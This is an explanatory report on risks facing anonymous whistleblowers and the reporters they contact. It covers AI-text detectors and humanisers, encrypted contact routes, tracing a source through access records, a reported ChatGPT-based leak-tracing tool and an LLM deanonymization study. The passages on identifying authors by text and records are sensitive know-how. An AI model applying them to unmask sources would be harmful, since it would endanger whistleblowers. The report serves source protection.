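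Detectors mostly use one of two methods. Some measure how predictable each word is to a language model, since AI tends to choose likely words. Others, including Pangram and GPTZero, are classifiers trained on large collections of human writing and AI-written counterparts. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) tested both products on reviews of scientific papers, and *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested them on the abstracts of academic articles.

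| Share that the detector labelled as AI | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviews from 2017 or earlier (Saha and colleagues) | 0% | 1% |
| Reviews written entirely by AI (Saha and colleagues) | 98.3% | 95.8% |
| Human reviews that AI had polished (Saha and colleagues) | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Human abstracts from 2013 to 2015 (Karr and colleagues) | 0% | 0% |
| New abstracts that AI wrote from the article (Karr and colleagues) | 97% | 84–85% |
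| Published abstracts that AI had refined (Karr and colleagues) | 64–80% | 38–49% |
| All AI-rewritten abstracts after a "humaniser" (Karr and colleagues) | 2–3% | 4% |

Both products did well on text written entirely by humans or entirely by AI. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found the same in a smaller test, in which neither product made a mistake on 200 human and 200 AI-generated texts. Saha and colleagues caution that the old human reviews may have been in the detectors' training data, which would inflate the results.

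The two studies report very different results for text that AI had only edited, partly because they tested different kinds of editing. Saha and colleagues told the AI to preserve the content and discarded any review that grew by more than a quarter. They also counted only the label "AI" as a detection, although both products can return "Mixed". Karr and colleagues asked for a rewrite that improved the prose and made it sound more human, and counted any score of at least 0.5 out of 1. A small change in the instructions to the AI, or in the threshold, could therefore determine whether a detector flags an honest author.

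The studies' results also differ on how easily AI text can evade detection. Karr and colleagues found that a commercial humaniser, software that rewrites AI text to escape detection, almost always worked. When Saha and colleagues paraphrased AI-written reviews to avoid detection, Pangram still labelled 92.8% of them "AI" or "Mixed", and GPTZero 86.7%. A reporter will rarely know which tool an author has used.

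A second detector is only a limited check on the first. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that GPTZero and an earlier version of Pangram disagreed on 118 of 1,000 newspaper articles. Detectors that agree may also be making the same mistake, since they learn from similar material. Error rates are also hard to measure on real documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) could measure false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT, but not how much AI text went undetected in later essays, because nobody knew which applicants had used AI.

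A genuine insider has good reasons to use AI, such as correcting their English if it is their second language or disguising a writing style that colleagues might recognise. An AI-text detector may therefore flag a genuine account and miss a hoax rewritten with a good humaniser, which is software that makes AI text harder to detect. Detectors also analyse wording, so they cannot show whether the events happened. An employee's account of a skipped safety test can be accurate even if a chatbot tidied the writing.

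Checking whether a leaked document is fabricated can put its source at risk. A reporter who pastes the text into an online detector gives a copy to the detector's operator, which may do business with the accused AI company.

### When a company calls real evidence fake

The more people know about AI forgeries, the easier it is to deny genuine evidence. The legal scholars Chesney and Citron named this effect the "liar's dividend". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains it in terms of probability, with a denial becoming more credible as people come to believe that fakes are more common. The delivery-app hoax may therefore have made denials more credible for companies that had nothing to do with it.

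A denial can help the accused even if it persuades few people. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof before the International Criminal Court* (2026) makes this point about war crimes trials, where a commander might claim that AI had cloned his voice. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) adds that such a claim may shift the burden of proving authenticity to the other side. A company accused by an anonymous author could benefit similarly, since reporters may spend weeks authenticating a file while customers wait.

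According to DeepDelver, Kaushik called the December 2025 warning to Delve's customers "AI-generated" and repeated this in a second email to a larger audience. The sender may have used AI to write the warning, but the exposed spreadsheet was real. Customers who dismissed the warning as AI-generated would have ignored an exposure of their data.

In his April 2026 statement, Kaushik gave examples of claims he considered false or misleading, which is more useful than a general denial, but he did not say any leaked audit report was forged. A company that believes a document is fake can often do more by naming the page it disputes, releasing the authentic version, or letting an independent examiner compare the two versions.

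Companies cannot always disprove a fabricated document by releasing the real one. Uber had no real version to release because no such report had ever existed, so a general denial was the natural response. It could still answer questions about its badges and departments, and Jones credits communications with Uber, along with AI detectors, with exposing the hoax. Reporters therefore have a reason to show a disputed document to the company, as long as doing so does not expose the source.

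Readers often judge authenticity by what they already believe. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a fake recording of Sudan's General al-Burhan and found that only 10.3% mentioned AI. Most people who distrusted the recording did so because it conflicted with their political views. People who already distrust a company may likewise accept a forged memo, and its supporters may reject a real one.

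Digital signatures could make signed material easier to authenticate, but they may make the problem worse for leaks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that once most authentic recordings are signed, people will become more suspicious of unsigned ones. Insiders often have to leak screenshots, photographs of a screen or files without their metadata, because a complete signed file might reveal who had access to it.

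## Do encrypted contact routes keep the sender unknown?

Sending a leaked file to a reporter creates new metadata, even if the insider has stripped the metadata from the file itself. End-to-end encryption hides what a message contains, but a company usually keeps a record of which accounts contacted each other and when. A reporter's promise of confidentiality does not cover these records. According to *Designing the next generation of SecureDrop* (2025), a talk about a submission system for newsrooms, the authorities can get a reporter's call and text logs from the phone company, and can go to the email provider too.

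Suppose Maya works at an AI company that skipped a safety test, and she writes to a reporter about it. Her employer, the reporter, and the operators of the messaging service and network she uses may each learn something different.

If Maya writes on a work laptop, her choice of contact route makes little difference, because monitoring software can record her screen before any app encrypts the message. Suppose she instead uses her own laptop or phone, as Psst advises its depositors to do.

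### Encrypted email

DeepDelver gave reporters an address at Proton, a Swiss company. Maya can open an account there without giving her name. Proton may ask her to confirm an email address or phone number to show that she isn't a spammer. According to Proton's *Privacy Policy*, the company stores these details only temporarily, unless it first scrambles them in a way it cannot reverse.

Who can read Maya's message depends on the reporter's email provider. If the reporter also uses Proton, Maya's browser encrypts the message and only the reporter's device can decrypt it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation, the nonprofit that develops SecureDrop, warns that email from Proton to Gmail has no end-to-end encryption by default, so Google could read it. Email from Gmail to Proton has none by default either, so a reporter who wrote to DeepDelver from Gmail left a readable copy with Google. Users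 can add their own encryption, but both people have to prepare for it.

Even when Maya and the reporter both use Proton, Proton can see their addresses, the subject line, the names of any attachments and the times of the message, but it cannot read the encrypted text. Maya could still give herself away by attaching a file whose name only her team uses. Her internet provider can see that she uses Proton but not what she writes, and her employer could see the same if she connected through the office network. The reporter learns her Proton address and whatever she chooses to write.

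Proton keeps no permanent record of IP addresses, which identify internet connections, unless a user turns that feature on or breaks its terms of service. But Proton says that it temporarily keeps the address from which someone created an account, and that a Swiss court can order it to start recording the address of a user under criminal investigation. The Freedom of the Press Foundation describes a case in which French authorities obtained such an order against a French climate activist.

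Payment details identified another user. 404 Media's *Proton Mail Helped FBI Unmask Anonymous ‘Stop Cop City’ Protester* reports that Proton gave the Swiss authorities payment data for an account linked to a movement against a police training centre in Atlanta. The Swiss authorities passed the data to the FBI, which used it to work out who was allegedly behind the account, without needing to decrypt any emails. Proton stores a paying customer's name and the last four digits of their credit card, though it also accepts cash and Bitcoin.

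Such orders have become common. Proton's *Transparency report* counts 26 legal orders in 2017 and 6,378 in 2023, and Proton complied with 5,971 of those in 2023. A critical blog post, *Proton helped the FBI unmask a protester then said they didn't*, counts 45,667 orders from 2017 to 2025, of which Proton complied with 40,389, or 88%. The post accuses Proton of rubber-stamping requests, which is too harsh for some years. Proton contested 21% of orders in 2021, though that share had fallen to 6% by 2023. The totals include every kind of investigation and do not show how many people were whistleblowers.

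Maya's employer could not obtain her records just by asking. Proton discloses data only in response to binding orders from the Swiss authorities, and foreign police have to go through those authorities. Claims like Delve's and Giga's that someone took their data illegally therefore matter in practice. If the police agree and open a criminal investigation, they may be able to request records that the company could not.

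### Signal

Signal encrypts every message end to end, so Maya does not need to know which provider the reporter uses. She registers with a phone number. Her phone encrypts her message, Signal's servers pass it on, and the reporter's phone decrypts it. The reporter sees the profile name she chose and, depending on her settings, her number. Her network's operator can see that she uses Signal but cannot read what she sends.

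Signal keeps far less user data than Proton. Signal (2026) published its response to a subpoena from a grand jury, a panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges in the United States. The grand jury wanted to know when the holders of 37 phone numbers had opened their accounts and last connected. Seven of the numbers had no account, Signal had nothing for the relevant period on another 24, and it supplied information on the remaining six. A court had initially barred Signal from mentioning the subpoena for a year, but lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) got that order changed.

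In October 2026, Signal received another subpoena, this time for "all customer or subscriber account information" on four numbers. anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026) reports that only one of the four had an account. Signal handed over the date and time that account was created and the date it last connected. According to Signal's *Government Requests*, this is nearly the same information it could provide in 2016.

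In both cases the investigators already had phone numbers. Signal's answers could confirm that a suspect used the app, which millions of people do, but not that the suspect had written to a reporter. The police would learn much more from Maya's phone or the reporter's, because the messages stay there until someone deletes them.

Google DeepMind has also made it less likely that anyone could read Maya's message by breaking the encryption. In November 2026 it published computer-checked proofs that Signal's code for one-to-one chats keeps messages secret, even from an attacker who controls the network and Signal's servers. Five people ran the project and finished in four weeks, using AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. To test the system, they put two repaired flaws back into a copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure.

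The proofs assume that each person already has the other's genuine identity key, so they do not apply if Maya first writes to someone posing as the reporter. They also do not cover "sealed sender", the feature that hides a sender's identity from Signal's servers.

### SecureDrop and Tor

SecureDrop tries to remove the outside provider altogether. The newsroom owns the servers and keeps them on its premises, so anyone with a legal order has to serve it on the newsroom, which can contest it. Maya reaches the system through Tor, a network of relays that volunteers run. Her message travels as follows:

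1. Maya opens the newsroom's SecureDrop page in Tor Browser. The browser wraps her request in several layers of encryption and sends it through a chain of relays. Each relay removes one layer and learns only where to send the request next.
2. The newsroom's server connects through relays of its own, and the two chains meet in the middle. The first relay knows Maya's IP address but not which site she is visiting. The server does not learn her address.
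3. The site gives her a codename, which she will need to log in again and read any reply.
4. She uploads her message, and the server encrypts it before storing it.
5. A journalist downloads the encrypted message, also through Tor, and decrypts it.

According to SecureDrop, the software does not record the source's IP address or any details of their browser or computer. It keeps the date and time of only the newest message from each source. The reporter learns nothing about Maya except what she writes and what her files contain, so they cannot be pressured into revealing a name they don't know. But her anonymity also makes her harder to believe. A reporter who wants to check that she works at the company may have to ask who she is, and if she answers, she becomes an ordinary confidential source.

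Anyone watching Maya's connection can see that she is using Tor, but not what she is using it for. Fewer people use Tor than Signal, so using it may attract attention, particularly on an office network. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* warns that Tor Browser also leaves traces on the source's computer. These traces normally do not include the sites visited, unless someone seizes the computer while the source is using it. Anyone who finds a written copy of Maya's codename can log in, read any replies she has not deleted, and write to the journalist as her.

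The server is another weak point because it encrypts Maya's message only after receiving it. An intruder in control of the server could read the message as it came in, so by the strict definition this is not end-to-end encryption. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) proposes an end-to-end encrypted replacement and aims to remove the need for servers on the premises. SecureDrop estimates that the recommended hardware costs $2,200 to $2,400. A newsroom also needs a trained administrator, which a one-person newsletter is unlikely to have.

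### Why journalists used a separate computer

A file from an unknown sender may contain malware that sends the newsroom's other documents to an attacker, and those documents could identify other sources. SecureDrop originally addressed this risk with the Secure Viewing Station, a computer that never connects to the internet or a local network.

The journalist downloaded the encrypted file on an ordinary laptop and used a USB drive to move it to the offline computer, the only one with the key to decrypt it. Because that computer was offline, a malicious file could not send anything out over the internet.

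In this design, the drive that ran the offline computer might hold the key and messages from several sources, so one malicious file could reach them all. The malware might then get data out by hiding it on the USB drive or by tricking the journalist into scanning a QR code. Staff also had to install security updates by hand and often did so late.

SecureDrop now replaces both computers with a single laptop. According to SecureDrop, the laptop runs Qubes, an operating system that divides it into isolated compartments that behave like separate computers. One compartment holds the decryption key and has no internet access. Each file opens in a temporary compartment, also without internet access, which the system destroys when the journalist closes the file. A serious flaw in Qubes could let an attacker send documents straight to the internet, which was harder with an offline machine. But the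 laptop installs updates automatically, and a malicious file cannot easily reach the others. The Freedom of the Press Foundation made this setup generally available in 2024 and is introducing it at every newsroom that uses SecureDrop.

Both arrangements protect documents after they arrive. They do nothing about records that Maya left at work when she opened the document.

| Route | What the service's operator can learn | What the network can learn, including her employer on office Wi-Fi | What the reporter learns |
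|---|---|---|---|
| **Proton to Proton** | Both addresses, subject line, attachment names and times; possibly an IP address or payment details | That Maya uses Proton | Her Proton address and the message |
| **Signal** | That her number has an account, when she opened it and the date it last connected | That she uses Signal | Her profile name, perhaps her number, and the message |
| **SecureDrop** | The time of her newest message; an intruder on the server could also read it | That she uses Tor | The message and files |

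### Hiding that anyone made contact

In all three cases, whoever runs the network can see that Maya uses a tool for private communication. That may be harmless if half her colleagues use Signal, but it could draw suspicion to her if she was the only person to open Tor in the week before a story appeared.

On 9 June 2025, the Guardian introduced a way around this by adding a feature called Secure Messaging to its news app. It built the feature with the University of Cambridge, based on a Cambridge design called CoverDrop. Every copy of the app regularly sends a small encrypted block of data, even if its user only reads the news. Most of these blocks contain nothing meaningful.

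When Maya writes to a Guardian journalist, the app puts her message into one of the blocks. Hackaday's *Secure communication buried in a news app* (2026) explains that the app encrypts real and dummy messages the same way, makes them the same length and sends them at the same times. According to the University of Cambridge, even a government watching the network cannot tell them apart. An observer learns that Maya has the Guardian's app on her phone, as many people do.

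The dummy messages are essential because, if the app sent data only when somebody had something to report, each transmission would point to a source. The protection also depends on how many people have the app, since a source who is its only user in the office has few people to hide among.

The Guardian intends the system for first contact with a journalist. Its code is open source, so other newsrooms can adopt it, but Maya cannot use it to reach a newspaper that hasn't adopted it. It also cannot keep her anonymous if her employer monitors the phone, or if the message contains something only she could have known.

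### How access records identify a source

Even if Maya's employer never sees her message, it may still work out who sent it. Companies often record who opens a document, who belongs to a chat channel and who accepts a meeting invitation. Each list may be long, but few people may appear on all of them.

Suppose Maya's company has 1,200 employees, and a newspaper quotes a test report, repeats a remark from a Slack channel, and describes a meeting where a manager dismissed the problem.

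| Record | People on the list | People on every list so far |
|---|---|---|
| Opened the test report | 60 | 60 |
| Could read the Slack channel | 90 | 14 |
| Attended the meeting | 12 | 3 |

The company has narrowed 1,200 suspects to three without intercepting anything. If the newspaper had left out the meeting, 14 would have remained. Reporters therefore have to weigh how much readers learn from each detail against how many suspects it rules out.

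The three remaining people are not necessarily guilty. If the lists were unrelated, almost no one would be on all three by chance. But the lists overlap because the same small team wrote the report, used the channel and went to the meeting, so a member who leaked nothing would also be on all three.

The method can also miss the source entirely. If one source showed the reporter the document and another described the meeting, neither may be on every list, and all three suspects could be innocent. A source could also have read the report over a colleague's shoulder or received a forwarded copy that the company did not log.

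Access records led investigators to Reality Winner, the American contractor who leaked a classified report to The Intercept. She sent it by post rather than through a digital contact route. According to the FBI's 2017 affidavit, an audit found that six people had printed the report and that, of the six, only Winner had email contact with the outlet on her work computer.

A company can make such a search easier by marking each copy differently. It might change one word, alter the spacing or add a faint pattern to the page. If a newspaper prints the page, the company can look up who received that version. A reporter can avoid reproducing some of these marks by describing the document instead, but readers then have less to check.

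Surveillance has also increased since some of the best-known leaks. In January 2022 Mark MacGann carried two suitcases of hard drives, phones and papers about Uber to a Geneva hotel to meet a Guardian reporter. He said in a webinar covered by GIJN that this would no longer happen, because employers watch their staff so closely. Jennifer Gibson of Psst told GIJN that the technology industry had responded to Frances Haugen's disclosures about Facebook by locking down information and monitoring employees more. MacGann and Gibson both work to help whistleblowers, and neither gave figures.

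### OpenAI's reported leak-tracing tool

A language model can search thousands of Slack messages for the ones relevant to a news story much faster than a person, who might need days. In February 2026 The Information reported, citing one person familiar with the matter, that OpenAI was using a "special version" of ChatGPT to do this.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about OpenAI's internal affairs appears, the security team reportedly gives the text to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The tool looks for files or channels that contain the published information, shows who had access to them, and suggests possible sources of the leak.

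Slack would be a rich source of such records. In *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, Palazzolo cites former employees who say everyone at OpenAI, a 3,000-person company, constantly discusses work there, though the article quotes no internal figures on its use.

The Decoder notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone with the tool. AIWI presents the tool's existence as established, although its entry lists only the one unnamed source. Connecting the tool with the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 would also be a guess.

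Based on its reported design, the tool would not need to read anyone's Signal messages, because it starts with the published story and works back through records the company already owns. It would be most useful when a story contains an unusual phrase or figure that appeared in only one small channel. If hundreds of people could read the information, it would produce hundreds of names. Like the three lists in Maya's case, it would identify people who could have leaked the information but would not show who did.

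The tool could discourage leaks even if it never catches anyone, because employees cannot know how well it works. According to AIWI, legal scholars have questioned whether the tool complies with California labour law, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has called for transparency.

### Writing habits and personal details

Anonymous authors also leave evidence in the text they publish, which anyone can analyse. The authorities may demand the platform's account records as well, as four social media users allege in ACLU of DC's *Lawsuit Alleges Sprawling Federal Grand Jury Investigation into Anonymous ICE Critics Online* (2026).

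Stylometry identifies authors by their writing habits. An analyst might count how often someone uses small words such as "of" and "while", or examine how they build sentences, and then look for the same habits in texts by known people. Analysts prefer these features because they depend less on the subject. Two engineers writing about the same safety test will use many of the same technical terms, so shared terms are weak evidence that one person wrote both texts.

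Language models can take the opposite approach and look for personal details. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether models could match pseudonymous accounts with real people or with other accounts. Their main method has four stages:

1. **Extract:** A model reads a person's posts and summarises clues such as their job, city, education and interests.
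2. **Search:** The system turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the candidates with the most similar lists.
3. **Reason:** A more capable model compares the best candidates and picks one, or declines to answer.
4. **Calibrate:** The system estimates how confident it is in each match, so that its user can ignore the doubtful ones.

The researchers needed to know the right answers to score the system, so for one test they used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from the forum Hacker News. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts, then had the system search about 89,000 accounts for the one that matched each profile.

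When 99% of the system's guesses were right (its precision), it found 45.1% of the people it could have found (its recall). That is about 445 of the 987 people, with four or five wrong guesses. An older method based on fixed categories such as employer and programming language found 0.1%.

The team also gave AI agents a description of a person and let them search the web, which cost $1 to $4 per person. Few people link their accounts to their real names, so in other tests the team split an ordinary Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts and asked the system to match them.

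| Test | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Agents identifying 338 Hacker News users from their posts | 67% | 90% |
| Agents identifying 33 scientists from one interview each | 27% | 82% |
| Matching LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 45.1% | 99% |
| Reuniting Reddit users' older and newer comments | About a third | 99% |
| Reuniting film fans who mentioned one film in both accounts | 3.1% | 90% |
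| Reuniting film fans who mentioned ten or more films in both | 48.1% | 90% |

The LinkedIn test is the closest to an employer's search, since a company knows who its employees are and wants to find out which one runs an account. The film results show that the amount of text matters a lot. Someone who posts under the same pseudonym for years gives the system far more text to analyze than someone who posts once.

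The results probably overstate the danger to a careful whistleblower. People who put a LinkedIn link on their forum profile were not trying to hide, and may have mentioned their jobs and home towns freely. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that their low rate of wrong guesses should still hold for other people, even if the system would identify fewer of them.

A company also cannot assume that the author is on its staff list. Suppose a tool correctly names 45% of authors who are on the list, never confuses one employee with another, and wrongly names an employee for 1% of outside authors. The company's confidence in a match should then depend heavily on what share of anonymous authors are on the list.

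| Of 10,000 anonymous posts | Employees correctly named | Employees wrongly named | Chance that a named employee wrote the post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 by employees | 450 | 90 | 83% |
| 100 by employees | 45 | 99 | 31% |

In the second row, most of the tool's matches are wrong, although it falsely matches only one outsider in a hundred. DeepDelver claimed to be a customer of Delve. If that is true, a search of Delve's staff could only have produced no match or a false one.

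The company can reduce such mistakes by acting only on the most confident matches. Lermen and colleagues simulated a case in which only one person in 10,000 had a match. Their system could still identify about 9% of the people who had one, and 90% of the matches it reported were correct. But a company investigating a single post has no set of known answers to help it decide how confident a match must be.

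The interviews with scientists are the best evidence on whether a single text can identify its source. Anthropic had published them after removing some identifying details, and the agents appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists and to get two others wrong. The researchers checked these matches by hand and could not be certain of them. The scientists had talked about their past research, so an agent could look for papers that matched. Maya's project may have left no public trace. In that case a stranger could not identify her this way, but her employer could by using its own project records.

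Maya might ask a chatbot to rewrite her post, which could disguise her style. But the post would still describe the same test, meeting and dates, and Lermen and colleagues relied mainly on what people wrote about. The chatbot's operator would also have a copy of her draft, and Halgand-Mishra warns that a court could order the operator to hand it over.

DeepDelver's first post was long and detailed, and it included the prices that the author's employer had negotiated with Delve. A stranger could do little with those prices, but unless DeepDelver had changed them, Delve could compare them with its sales records and perhaps narrow the author down to the staff of one customer.

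## What do backups preserve, and whom do they expose?

Backups protect a post from other people's attempts to remove it, but they also preserve anything the author included by mistake. If DeepDelver had noticed the risk a day later and deleted the prices from the post, the backups would still have contained them.

An anonymous author has good reasons to make backups despite the risk of exposure. The host may remove a post that breaks its rules, the accused company may demand removal, and an author who loses access to the account may be unable to recover it without proving who they are. HonestAGI's analysis of Huawei's Pangu model disappeared from GitHub, but people could still examine it because copies survived.

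Copies also record what the accused company used to publish. EBU Spotlight's *Advanced Wayback Machine and archival OSINT*, a guide for journalists, recommends web archives for retrieving and authenticating deleted pages. For example, old copies of Delve's trust pages could show whether Delve removed its claim of live monitoring shortly before the first post, as DeepDelver alleged. However, an accused company could block archives from saving its pages, as many news outlets have. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that The New York Times and The Guardian have done so too, for fear that AI companies will collect training data from the archive.

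### What each service keeps

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine saves a page's text and images separately. *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web* (Aturban, Klein and colleagues, 2023) describes a news page whose logo was saved about three minutes after the text. For other pages the gap can be years. The date of the archived text therefore does not prove when the archive saved each image, which matters for DeepDelver because much of the evidence is in screenshots.

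Archive.today saves a page when a user asks it to, and keeps a screenshot and a copy with working links. It does not store spreadsheet files, so its copy of Delve's spreadsheet records what the page displayed, without the file's formulas or editing history.

| Service | What it stores | Who can delete it | Evidence of date and integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wayback Machine** | The page's text, images and other parts | The Internet Archive | A time stamp for the main text; other parts may be older or newer |
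| **Archive.today** | A copy of the page and a screenshot | Its unidentified operator | A date that only the operator can vouch for |
| **File host** | Complete files | The uploader or the host | Usually an upload date, which does not show where a file came from |
| **Code-sharing site** | Files and the history of changes to them | The account holder or the site, though other people's copies may remain | An identifier calculated from each version's contents; the author can set false dates |

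An anonymous author who posts evidence on a code-sharing site may accidentally publish their real name with it. Git, the software behind GitHub, labels each change with the name and email address set on the author's computer.

Archives can disappear too. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) followed 16,627 archived pages at 17 public archives for 14 months and found that some archives had periods when none of their tracked pages were available. Some archives had moved their collections elsewhere. The study counted a page as missing if its address, capture time or response code had changed, so some "missing" pages may have survived in a slightly different form. WebCite, an archive popular with scholars, was offline from October 2021 to June 2023 and no longer accepts new pages.

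### DeepDelver's three links

The three archive links at the top of DeepDelver's first post lead to only two independent archives, because archive.is and archive.ph are both addresses of Archive.today. Those two links end in different codes, so Archive.today probably saved the post twice. Having two addresses helps if somebody blocks one, although Archive.today asked people in January 2019 to stop linking to archive.is because it might stop working. Neither address helps if the operator closes the service or alters its copies.

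An archive creates a backup's address only when it saves the page, so DeepDelver must have edited the post after all three backups were made, at least to add the links. Readers can compare the Wayback Machine's copy with the current post to see what else has changed. Substack also emailed subscribers a shortened version, which neither DeepDelver nor Delve can take back.

DeepDelver protected the article better than the evidence:

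| Material | Where the post's backup links lead | Independent services |
|---|---|---|
| The article | The Wayback Machine and Archive.today | 2 |
| The spreadsheet | Archive.today | 1 |
| The draft reports | A file host | 1 |

If the file host deleted the reports, the archived article would remain, but its link to them would no longer work. Other people may have copies, since DeepDelver wrote that the reports had already been circulating. Even so, a reader who finds the article in ten years may be able to read the accusations but not the files behind them.

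### Can Archive.today's copies serve as evidence?

The only linked copy of the spreadsheet is on a service that had altered some of its own pages shortly before DeepDelver's post.

Nobody has publicly established who runs Archive.today. On 30 October 2025 the site posted what appeared to be a subpoena from the FBI to Tucows, the Canadian company that registered its domain name. 404 Media's *FBI Tries to Unmask Owner of Infamous Archive.is Site* reports that the FBI demanded the customer's name and addresses for a criminal investigation, without describing the alleged crime. heise online's *Archive.today* cautioned that nobody had yet been able to verify the document. An investigation raises the risk that the service will close, though it does not show that the archive's copies are false. Russia blocked the site in March 2026 and Spain in August, so many readers there cannot easily open two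 of DeepDelver's three backups.

In January 2026 Archive.today added hidden code to the page that checks whether a visitor is human. The code made visitors' browsers send repeated requests to a blog by Jani Patokallio, who had investigated the identity of Archive.today's operator in 2023. This was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which floods a site with requests from many computers. Anyone who opened an archived page could have taken part without knowing.

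*English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026) reports that editors were already debating whether to keep linking to archive.today when evidence of altered pages emerged on 18 February. The archive's operator had replaced one of their own aliases with Patokallio's name. Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today* (2026) reports that the altered pages were copies of somebody else's blog post. On 20 February the editors decided to remove almost 700,000 links to the archive. The ban includes archive.is and archive.ph, as heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links* confirms. DeepDelver relied on both domains less than a month later.

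The main objection to the ban was that many pages survive only on Archive.today. One editor argued that only one case of tampering, in unusual circumstances, had been proven, and complained that the discussion had closed about seven hours after that case was reported. Mitchsavl reports a gap of two days. The French Wikipedia also adopted the ban, but an administrator declined to extend it to every Wikimedia project because too many pages used the links.

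The objectors have a point, because a few changes made in a personal feud do not suggest that the operator edited pages about Delve, in which they have no known interest. But the operator has altered copies before, so readers should look for corroboration before relying on one. The Wayback Machine also saved DeepDelver's article, which makes that copy easy to check. Readers can compare the spreadsheet's rows with the draft reports, which contain many of the same values, down to the random typing. Anyone who altered those values would also have had to change the reports on the file host to match.

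People have questioned the Wayback Machine's copies too. In April 2018, after offensive posts on her old blog came to light, the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with the blog, its archived copies, or both. The Internet Archive denied that anyone had hacked its pages. Aturban and colleagues argue that it would have had a stronger case if an independent service could have confirmed that the copies were unchanged.

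### What a hash can prove

A cryptographic hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file and that nobody can turn back into the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. With a common method called SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

Suppose Maya, the employee in the earlier example, has a report about the skipped safety test. On 1 March she posts its hash on a public forum but keeps the report private. In June she gives the report to a journalist, who calculates the hash and gets the same string. The journalist can be confident that the file existed by 1 March and has not changed since. But the hashes would also match if Maya had forged the report in February, so the journalist still has to find out where it came from.

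Posting a hash can also expose Maya. Her employer could hash its own files and learn which one she had copied. If the company had marked every employee's copy differently, the match could identify her. She could prevent this by adding a long string of random characters to the file before hashing it, then giving the journalist that version.

A changed hash is weak evidence that someone tampered with an archived web page. Aturban and colleagues downloaded the same 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days. Each page should have stayed the same, but 88.45% produced more than one hash, and about one in six of those produced a different hash every time. Hashes can change for innocent reasons, such as banners that the archive adds, scripts that run differently on each visit, and images that the archive replaces with copies from another date.

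*Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework* (2019) proposed storing the hashes of archived pages in several independent archives, so that anyone who altered a page would also have to alter its hash in the other archives. This would make the hashes hard to falsify, but it would not prevent the false alarms that Aturban and colleagues later measured. An author can avoid those by saving the article as a single file, such as a PDF, and publishing that file's hash. Hashes of leaked files would also help readers notice a substitution, because the owner of a shared folder can often replace files without changing the link.

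### When the copy contains other people's secrets

A backup of leaked files preserves everything in them, including pages the whistleblower may never have read, while a backup of an article preserves only what its author chose to write. The Delve drafts contained the signatures and network diagrams of customers whom DeepDelver mostly described as Delve's victims. A company can redesign its network, at some expense, but its staff can do little about a published signature.

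When Delve closed access to the spreadsheet and the reports in December, it hid evidence against itself but also protected its customers. Anyone who kept the files available preserved access to the evidence but also left those customers exposed. In April Kaushik wrote that Delve had notified the customers it knew were affected. This may have helped them take precautions, but it could not retrieve the files.

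Distributed Denial of Secrets (DDoSecrets), a collective that publishes leaked and hacked data, handled a comparable problem differently. In May 2025 somebody hacked TeleMessage, an Israeli company that makes modified versions of Signal and other messaging apps so organisations can archive staff messages. The hacker obtained copies of a server's working memory, some containing readable messages. Lee (2025) reports in *DDoSecrets publishes 410 GB of heap dumps, hacked from TeleMessage's archive server* that the collective gave the data only to journalists and researchers because it contained so much personal information.

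The public could still examine some of the evidence against TeleMessage. Lee, a member of DDoSecrets, had published the source code of the modified Signal app and used it with some of the hacked data to show that the company had falsely advertised end-to-end encryption. Readers could follow that argument without seeing strangers' messages.

Restricting access has disadvantages. The collective decides who counts as a researcher, other readers have to trust those researchers' findings, and any recipient could leak the data. But far fewer people can misuse the data than if anyone could download it.

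DeepDelver could have made a similar compromise by publishing the test results from all 259 Type II reports with the customers' names removed and giving the complete files to reporters. Readers could still have counted the identical conclusions, because the search for repeated sentences used text versions of the reports and did not need diagrams or images of signatures. They would have had more trouble telling whether the text was genuine, since repeated paragraphs are easy to fake, but reporters and customers with their own copies could have checked that for them.

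### Removing or correcting a copy

Delve probably could not get the article removed from the Wayback Machine just by objecting to it. Internet Archive's *How do I request to remove something from archive.org?* invites people to ask to exclude their own site or account, but does not promise to grant the request. Internet Archive's *Wayback Machine Exclusion Request* requires the person asking to have held the site's domain name, its hosting account or the user account that posted the material. DeepDelver would qualify, and Substack might, but Delve would not.

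A company can also use copyright to seek removal. The Internet Archive's *Exclusions from the Wayback Machine* describes an early case in which lawyers for the Church of Scientology claimed to own archived material and the Internet Archive removed it. Delve would have little claim to DeepDelver's own writing, but Delve, its auditors or its customers might claim copyright in the draft reports.

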